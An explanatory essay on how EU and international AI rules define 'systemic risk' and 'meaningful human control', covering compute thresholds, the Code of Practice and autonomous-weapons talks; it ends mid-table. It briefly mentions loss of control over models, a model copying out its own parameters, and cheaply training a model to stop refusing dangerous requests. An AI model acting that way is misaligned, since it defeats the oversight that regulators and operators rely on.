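# How AI rules define systemic risk and meaningful human control

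## What the two terms have to do in an accountability system

Lawmakers and diplomats use the terms "systemic risk" and "meaningful human control" when they write rules for artificial intelligence, but neither term has an agreed definition. Systemic risk generally means a risk to a whole system, as when one bank's failure drags down other banks. The European Union's AI Act gives the term a narrower meaning tied to the most capable AI models, whose developers have extra duties. Meaningful human control, a term that came out of talks on autonomous weapons, is the requirement that people continue to know enough about an automated system, and have enough power over it, to direct it and answer for it.

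The lack of agreement matters when somebody has to apply the terms to a case. If a company trains a new language model and offers it to customers in France, its lawyers need to know whether the rules on systemic risk cover the model. If software proposes a target, an army officer approves it within seconds, and the strike kills a family, an investigator needs to know whether the officer controlled that decision. The officer may have to answer for it if she did, but otherwise perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible, a situation that lawyers and philosophers call a responsibility gap.

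### What accountability consists of

Both cases depend on accountability, a word people use for almost anything good in public life. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about EU institutions, but his definition also fits companies and armies fairly well.

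Scholars disagree about that last element. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who want at least the possibility of a sanction, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences", since an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but can still get people redress. On this account, a developer that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, which is useful, but it is not accountable until a particular body can question the report and act on the answers.

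The EU now has a working example, in which the AI Office is the forum and the providers of general-purpose AI models are the actors. These models can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the providers, gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches of requests, one about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. *The EU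 AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

When a whole company is being questioned, the forum may want to know who inside it was in charge of what. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, addresses this by having each provider allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this allocation because it is where clarification is most needed.

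### Four jobs for a legal definition

In an accountability relationship, lawmakers can use a definition to do any of four things: decide whom the law binds, state the duty, supply the test for breach, or settle what evidence the forum needs. A speed limit easily covers all four. It binds drivers of motor vehicles and requires them to stay at or below 50. A driver doing 60 has broken the limit, and a radar reading proves it.

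Terms like systemic risk and meaningful human control cover much less of this, and they cover different parts of it. Whether either is a good definition depends on the job, because a term can work well for one job and be nearly useless for another. A phrase that picks out the right twenty companies may not help a judge decide whether any of them did enough.

### Systemic risk as a trigger and a scope

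The term "systemic risk" mainly determines whom the law binds and what they have to assess. The chief example is the AI Act, a binding EU regulation in force since 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, distinguishes providers from deployers. Roughly, a provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system for anything other than private purposes.

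They also separate models from systems, though less clearly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found the boundary ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 its model was GPT-3.5.

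The difference between an AI model and the system built around it has mattered in legal cases. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app outside the model had elicited the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but the data may well have stayed in the model.

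The AI Act treats systemic risk as a property of models. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

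That figure measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 116 days to reach it. The company with customers in France can therefore get a first answer by counting operations. If it started from somebody else's model, it may also need to do some legal work, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear that not every company that modifies a model takes on all the duties of a provider.

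Once a model is classed as having systemic risk, the term also defines what its provider has to look for. *Article 55*, as reproduced on the website of the compliance firm Prighter, requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level.

The term is much less useful for the other two jobs. *Article 55* sets no figure for how much risk may remain after mitigation, so a regulator who thinks a company has done too little has to argue that case. As evidence of compliance, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard. Under *Article 55*, a provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The methods for producing some of that evidence do not seem settled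 either. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for input on embedded evaluations of these models.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediary services, uses a count of users to decide which platforms and search engines are "very large" and therefore bound by its risk rules. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the Union, or 10% of its population. Companies that meet it must assess systemic risks at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34, as given in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), covers risks from a service's design, functioning and use. The Commission and national coordinators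 share enforcement. AI developers have more to gain than these platforms from disputing what a systemic risk is, because classification under the AI Act depends on the answer, while the platforms are bound by the Digital Services Act either way.

### Human control as a duty and a ground for responsibility

People who argue for meaningful human control mostly want it to state a duty that somebody must remain able to understand, direct and stop the machine. The term has no user count or compute threshold. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV.

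In November 2026 the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (broadly, weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention). They left open whether the instrument will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The decision creates no new restrictions in the meantime.

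Until then, armies are still bound by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges them to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Some lawyers think this may be enough. Leah West of Carleton University, whose argument appears in Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* (2024), holds that autonomous weapons can fit within existing humanitarian law. She worries that commanders may depend on such systems and so expose themselves to criminal liability. If West is right, a court could judge the officer in the example without any new term, by asking what the officer knew about the system and whether she should have used it. Those who want a treaty reply that existing law does not settle which decisions a commander may hand to a machine.

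Meaningful human control can also be a ground for responsibility after harm has occurred. If the officer understood what the software could do, had time to think and could have refused, a court has good reason to treat the strike as her decision. Control thus helps to identify the accountable actor from the facts of an event, whereas the AI Act uses systemic risk to identify the actor in advance from the properties of a model.

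Richard Moyes, who coined the term "meaningful human control", and the researcher Heather Roff drew up a list of what it requires, and Project Ploughshares includes "mechanisms for accountability" among the items. That requirement makes sense for a state designing a whole military system, but it is nearly circular for a court trying to assign blame, because the court is asking whether there was control in order to decide who is accountable. The negotiators have not resolved this difficulty. A court would have to base its finding on the other items, such as accurate information and the chance to intervene in time.

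The AI Act has a similar duty, called human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category separate from models with systemic risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Most of these requirements concern what the design makes possible. Even if a provider met them in full, an overseer could still approve everything without reading it, so proof that a system allowed oversight does not prove that anyone controlled a given decision. Regulators cannot enforce the article yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to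 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested terms

Critics often call both terms vague, which can mean several things. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were both over 21. "That's too vague," she replied, because her scheme covered some children up to 26. She was missing information, which he could have supplied by giving their ages. In the sense that matters here, a term is vague if it has borderline cases that more information does not settle. "Meaningful" is vague in this way. An officer who studies a target for an hour with full access to the intelligence has meaningful control if anyone does, and one who presses a button by reflex does not.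 People will disagree about some officers between these extremes, even with the whole record in front of them.

"Systemic risk" has different meanings in two EU laws. In the AI Act, it is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while under the Digital Services Act it can come from an ordinary recommendation feed if the platform is large enough. A company that runs a huge platform and also trains a frontier model may have to write two "systemic risk" assessments about quite different things.

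A term is contested if people disagree about it because they want different things. Meaningful human control is clearly contested in this sense. According to Project Ploughshares, the United States fears that the requirement would slow its weapons down and invite scrutiny of systems it already has, and it has promoted other phrases, such as "appropriate care". Many other states think that keeping people in charge of killing is worth some loss of speed, so a clearer definition would not resolve the disagreement.

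These faults call for different repairs. A drafter can fix ambiguity by stating which meaning applies in which law, and can reduce vagueness by setting a threshold, even a slightly arbitrary one like 10^25. Neither method helps much with a contested term, which people have to settle by a vote or a bargain. Sometimes the bargain is to leave the term unclear so that states can sign a text they read differently. That becomes a problem if a penalty later depends on the term. In the United States, a court can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it requires, a test that the First Amendment Encyclopedia traces to a 1926 Supreme Court case. In 1983 the Court overturned a California law that required people loitering in the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification.

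Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what the law requires, while a standard leaves that to whoever applies it. The compute threshold is a rule. Article 14 is mostly a standard, requiring oversight "commensurate with the risks", but it also contains a rule. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although law enforcement and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. An inspector can check for two confirmations in a few minutes, but it is harder to find out whether either person really looked at the match.

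## Systemic risk as a product of the most capable models

Lawmakers attached the threshold of 10^25 operations to a much less precise definition. They needed that definition because general-purpose models did not fit the law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk by their use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that a model with no particular purpose is hard to place in any of the four. ChatGPT's sudden popularity then made the problem urgent. The treatment of such models became one of the most controversial issues in the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Under the resulting law, developers of the most capable models have extra duties regardless of how their customers use the models.

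### The definition, part by part

Under Article 3(65), in the text that the European Commission publishes, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) ties those capabilities to whatever the most advanced models can do, so the definition compares a model with its contemporaries instead of setting a fixed level of danger.

Under the Act, the risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because they have harmed, or could foreseeably harm, people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general. Since foreseeable effects count, a regulator does not have to wait for harm to occur. Either reason is enough, so a model that half of Europe's offices rely on might qualify through its reach alone.

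The last requirement is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If 500 software firms build the same model into their accounting tools, a flaw in the model can appear in all of those tools. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes this as vertical spread and contrasts it with the horizontal spread among a platform's users that the Digital Services Act addresses.

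Hacker and colleagues think a model should have to meet this whole definition before its provider owes the extra duties. They argue that high-impact capabilities must be necessary but not sufficient, although Article 51 seems at first to cover any model that has them. On that reading, they object, even a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by contrast, a model has systemic risk from the moment it has these capabilities, and a provider that disagrees has to show why its model is an exception.

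### Counting the operations

The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines first address whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative test is whether the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate either language or, from text, images or video. The test has exceptions. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model that fails the test can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

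A general-purpose model then faces the higher threshold of 10^25. For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process corrects it.

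Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. This is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption does not apply. Its developer would have to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

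Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

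The general rule in the guidelines is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Compute for safety testing does not count, nor does compute for research experiments that only teach the staff something.

Providers may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can benefit from a very large training run that isn't counted in its own total, so the total may understate how capable it is.

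The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that is just over the threshold. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to make their estimates before they finish training.

The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, and Hacker and colleagues say the figure is already under scrutiny. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, also entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital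 Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It is less clear whether the Commission has revised its guidelines. Their download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the version published on 18 July 2025.

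### Later training and modified models

Developers usually keep training a model after the first large run, and they may release several versions of it. The European Commission treats all of these as one model, whose life begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it, before and after release. Giving an update a new name does not reset the compute count. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 3.7 × 10^24 operations to improve it, the total would reach the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, and those above it to assess and mitigate risks for as long as the model is in use.

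According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk, a third is at least 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk itself. Most companies that adapt a model for their own products will use far less than this. A company that exceeds the limit with an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for its own modification, but with a systemic-risk model it takes on the full set, including notifying the Commission.

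Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of drafts, stresses that the one-third test applies only to these downstream companies and is only "indicative". The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge likewise expects the Commission to judge significant changes case by case. That flexibility may matter because compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. A company might need very little compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the one-third test alone would not make that company a provider.

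### Rebuttal and designation

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it is trained. Companies reserve computing capacity well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate, before the large training run starts, whether the model will meet the threshold.

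The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply benchmark results or forecasts of them. To rebut the presumption, its arguments must "manifestly" call into question whether the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if the Commission accepts the arguments, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

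A provider cannot get an exemption by pointing to its safeguards. In its guidelines, the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the safeguards help the provider manage. This conflicts with Hacker and colleagues' example of near-perfect safeguards. The Commission's position seems more workable, because somebody has to check that the safeguards work, and a provider exempted because of its safeguards would also avoid that check.

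The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Hacker and colleagues note that only one of these criteria concerns compute. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission also mentions the number of users, scalability, access to tools and evaluations of the model's capabilities. It says autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. After the Commission designates a model this way, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must then give new reasons.

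Designation makes the system less predictable than the threshold suggests. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations knows it does not have to notify on grounds of compute, but it cannot be sure that it will stay outside the rules. This uncertainty is the trade-off for being able to cover a dangerous model that was trained with little compute.

### The risks in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not list those risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must report an incident if somebody steals the model's parameters or the model copies them out itself.

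The July 2025 Code of Practice contains the list that Article 55 lacks. As Hacker and colleagues summarise it, Appendix 1 begins with the five areas from the legal definition in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives the essential attributes of a systemic risk, which come from the same article. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the market and be able to spread at scale.

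Six contributing characteristics help providers recognise systemic risks. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach. It may develop very fast, compound with other harms or be difficult to reverse. It may also be asymmetric, meaning that a few people or events can cause great damage. Help with making a biological weapon has nearly all of these characteristics. Bias in hiring software grows with reach and can be hard to undo, but it does not obviously get worse as models become more capable.

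The appendix ends with four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, such as help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

This list was a compromise. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code's negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or to give equal weight to risks such as discrimination, which may already affect many people but whose harm providers would find harder to quantify. The final list mostly covers extreme dangers. Fundamental rights are among the five areas at the start of the appendix, but the list at the end covers them only to a limited extent, under manipulation. By contrast, the European Commission's introduction to its guidelines mentions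 risks to fundamental rights first when it explains what systemic risks include.

Measure 2.1 of the Code still requires providers to look beyond the four named risks, through a structured process that considers all five areas. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will be enough to bring discrimination, false information or environmental damage back in, because providers and the AI Office will focus on the four. Their prediction is plausible, since a company with a limited testing budget will probably spend it on the risks the regulator has named.

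### The case for starting from capability

The best argument for the EU's approach is that a regulator can apply it early, without proof that the model has hurt anyone. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and the Commission can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. If the definition were based on actual damage, much of the evidence would come too late, particularly if the developer had already published the model's parameters and could not recall them.

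The approach also affects few companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) put the number that develop such models at "a handful", though it expected this might change. Hacker and colleagues say that many language models now on the market would exceed the threshold, so the figure may already be out of date. Even so, a company that can pay for 10^25 operations can probably also pay for serious safety testing. The approach mostly leaves university laboratories and small firms alone. If 500 companies have built products on one model, it makes sense to ask its developer to find any flaws, because those companies cannot see how the developer trained it.

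The approach also relies on danger growing with capability, a claim that Recital 110 of the Act makes about systemic risks in general. The claim is most convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, since a model that cannot write working attack code is not much use to an attacker. Hacker and colleagues, who criticize the definition, accept that such a risk could be present in older models and still be far greater in newer ones. The claim is weaker for discrimination or false information, which a mediocre model can produce in large quantities.

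Compute is also only a stand-in for capability. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" when explaining its test for general-purpose models, but defends it as the most suitable measure at present because providers can estimate it fairly easily. A direct test of capability would be more accurate, but nobody could run that test until the provider had built the model.

### What "specific" means

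The word "specific" in Article 3(65) determines which risks a provider has to assess. A risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities is not a systemic risk under the Act, however serious it is. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read the word.

This definition of systemic risk could apply to whole categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, so that a category would be systemic only if the most advanced models alone posed it. Very few categories would then qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, though less effectively.

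Someone could instead read a risk as specific to the most advanced models if its level is significantly higher in them than in less advanced ones. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Suppose an older model helps an amateur complete one in ten of the steps to make a pathogen, and a new model helps the same person complete seven in ten. On this reading, biological risk would be specific to the new model, even though the older one also posed some. But if both models reject qualified women for jobs at the same rate, the discrimination is not specific to either, and it would not be systemic even if it affected millions of people.

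Under the broadest reading, the advanced models need only have the capability in question, even if other models have it too. The ability to generate text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false output presented as fact) could both be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the reading based on levels of risk prevails. It fits both the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. The more open reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51, which measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and compute. There would be little point in measuring them that way if the term covered something as ordinary as writing text. The Code and the Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

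Their argument is persuasive as an interpretation of the text, but the reading is awkward to apply. The Act doesn't specify which older model a provider should compare its own with, or how much higher the risk must be for the difference to be significant. The comparison also changes over time. Once last year's models can help with most steps of an attack, a new model that helps with the same steps adds little risk. Its provider could then argue that the risk is no longer systemic, even though the danger to the public has not decreased.

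### Objections to "most advanced" and "Union market"

Hacker and colleagues think the Act makes a basic mistake by reserving systemic risk for the most advanced models. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others, and to older AI in banks that keeps failing. They also describe a "moving target problem": a model can lose its systemic-risk status because somebody released a better one, even though nothing about the model or its users has changed. If progress slowed and many models were about equally good, it would be unclear which counted as the most advanced.

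The Commission's guidelines state that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. In practice, the compute presumption limits how much the standard shifts, because the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. Article 52 lets a provider rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, and lets it ask for reassessment if the Commission has designated its model. The article does not describe a procedure for a model that crossed the threshold but has since fallen behind the most advanced models, so such a model may well keep its status, at least for a while.

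A defender of the Act can answer the example of the nude pictures by saying that systemic risk is only one of the Act's tools, and that a less advanced model with a harmful use belongs under another. Lawmakers dealt with the systems that make such pictures directly, through the ban in the Digital Omnibus, and did not need to call the models systemically risky. This reply depends on the other tools existing, so it is weaker for harms that no ban covers and for which the EU has postponed the high-risk rules.

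Hacker and colleagues think lawmakers may sensibly limit the duties in Article 55 to large companies or to models above a certain amount of compute, to spare small firms or save the regulator's time. But they object that the Act presents this choice about enforcement as a fact about where systemic risk comes from. They would define the risk separately, using four criteria that include irreversible harm and cascading effects, and then state which models the duties cover.

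Their other objection is that the phrase "Union market" could be read narrowly, to count only commercial effects. If a model spreads lies about a minority, the harm to dignity and democracy may be severe while the effect on trade is hard to detect. The narrow reading has some support because the legal basis of the general-purpose rules is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which is about harmonising the internal market. But the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis, and its drafters did not limit systemic risk to market effects.

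Hacker and colleagues prefer to read "market" broadly. They argue that the EU's market is constructed by law and that fundamental rights are part of that construction, so serious damage to those rights also damages the market. The definition supports this reading by listing harm to fundamental rights among the possible causes of a market impact. They admit that this is not conclusive, because the wording still treats the market impact as something separate that a regulator would have to show.

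A company that wants to do less could use several of these disputes to its advantage. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by the research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis, who asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. He objects to using both "high-impact" and "significant impact" in one definition because he thinks it obscures where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the internal market. He worries that a provider could admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or say that it fits none of the Code's categories.

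Karathanasis was writing about a draft of the Code that included discrimination in its categories. The final list of specified risks does not, which makes the second of those arguments easier for a provider to use. He gives no example of a company using it. The ambiguity is probably more useful for keeping a risk assessment short than for avoiding the rules altogether, because the compute threshold usually decides whether the rules apply to a company.

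### A protein model below the threshold

A model could also be dangerous without taking much compute to train. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, believe ESM3 may be an example. ESM3 is a family of models from EvolutionaryScale that work with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's description and the model fills in the rest, so users can design new proteins on a computer. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through its own service, which filters requests for safety.

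Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. These are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, and nobody has checked them in a laboratory. The paper also cites researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. There is therefore little evidence that ESM3 itself is dangerous, but the legal problem would be the same for any protein model that was.

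ESM3 falls outside the rules because it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It also does not produce human language, so it fails the indicative test for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act itself is broader than the guidelines. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, and ESM3 can perform many different tasks with proteins.

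The paper's figure for the training compute of the smallest version looks wrong. It is given as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. But 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × the 771 billion tokens cited in the paper is only about 6.5 × 10^21. Training would have required more than 150 passes through the data to reach the higher figure, which probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the version that anyone can download is below both thresholds, and the case for regulating it depends even more on what it can do.

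The Commission can designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, but only if it first accepts that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, which suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind. The Commission's guidelines leave room to treat ESM3 as general-purpose, since a model that fails the indicative test can still qualify if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not specify whether several kinds of protein design amount to a wide range.

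Qureshi and colleagues therefore also want the Commission to revise the language requirement in its guidelines, which it can do without new legislation. A more thorough change would let the Commission designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, general-purpose or not, but the Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act. Either change would be more useful for future models than for the smallest ESM3, because the usual safeguard for such a model is to restrict who can use it, and that would not stop people who have already downloaded it.

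## Systemic risk as the breakdown of a connected system

ESM3 is a difficult case for the EU because the AI Act ties systemic risk to what a single model can do. Economists, who used the term long before it was applied to AI, usually look at how the parts of a system depend on each other. On their view, a mediocre model that many banks, hospitals and ministries relied on could pose more systemic risk than a far more capable model with few users.

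### The term in finance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the real economy and the functioning of the internal market. The current wording, from 2019, adds that all types of intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree". The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, reserving systemic risk for the most advanced models. Both laws are concerned with the market, but Hacker and colleagues think this concern suits finance better than AI.

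In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to its parts. Their paper, *What Is Systemic Risk*, treats correlation between failures as the evidence for it. If one bank fails, its managers may have been incompetent, but if forty fail in the same month, something probably connects them.

Economists disagree about how failures in a financial system are connected. Kaufman and Scott found that by systemic risk, some mean a big shock that hits nearly everyone at once. Others mean a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, which loses more than its capital and defaults on a debt to Bank C. A third meaning is a common shock, in which one bank fails and depositors, who can't tell which other banks hold the same bad loans, pull their money out of every bank that looks similar, even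 those that lent the failed bank nothing.

Kaufman and Scott found little evidence that the chain reaction most people picture brings down healthy banks. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer protected them all. Congressional staff later calculated that without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar. None would have at 10 cents, which was still more than twice the actual loss. Trouble at one US bank spread almost only to banks with similar loans that faced the same shock.

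If Kaufman and Scott's finding about American banks also applies to AI, regulators should worry less about one system passing its errors to the next than about many systems having the same weakness. However, Kaufman and Scott wrote before the 2008 crisis, and American banks may be a poor guide to language models.

The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz was also dissatisfied with the existing definitions. In *Systemic Risk*, Schwarcz (2008) compared three and found that they differed on what the trigger is and whose losses count. They shared only the idea of a trigger that causes a chain of bad economic consequences. Hacker and colleagues attribute one of the three definitions, which describes successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets, to Schwarcz, but he was quoting Kaufman.

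Schwarcz argues that systemic risk persists because it works like the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass runs out. A firm that takes a risk keeps the profit, while part of the danger falls on everyone else in the system, so no firm has enough reason to hold back unless the law gives it one.

### Scoring a bank

In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, written six years after Kaufman and Scott's work, the economist John Taylor reviewed the research to see whether officials could use the term "systemic risk" to identify systemically important firms in advance. He found the term as "vague and amorphous" as before.

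Bank supervisors have since worked around this problem by choosing things to measure. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out their method for estimating how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, but not how likely the bank is to fail. Five categories count for 20% each: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard it would be for customers to replace the bank's services) and complexity.

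Each of the five categories has one to four indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample made up mainly of the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300 on that indicator. Supervisors average the indicator scores within each category, then average the five category scores.

Suppose a medium-sized bank specialises in processing payments and in holding securities for investors, a service called custody. Its figures might look like this:

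| Category | Bank's share of the sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 1.5% | 150 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims 2.0%, liabilities 1.6% | 180 |
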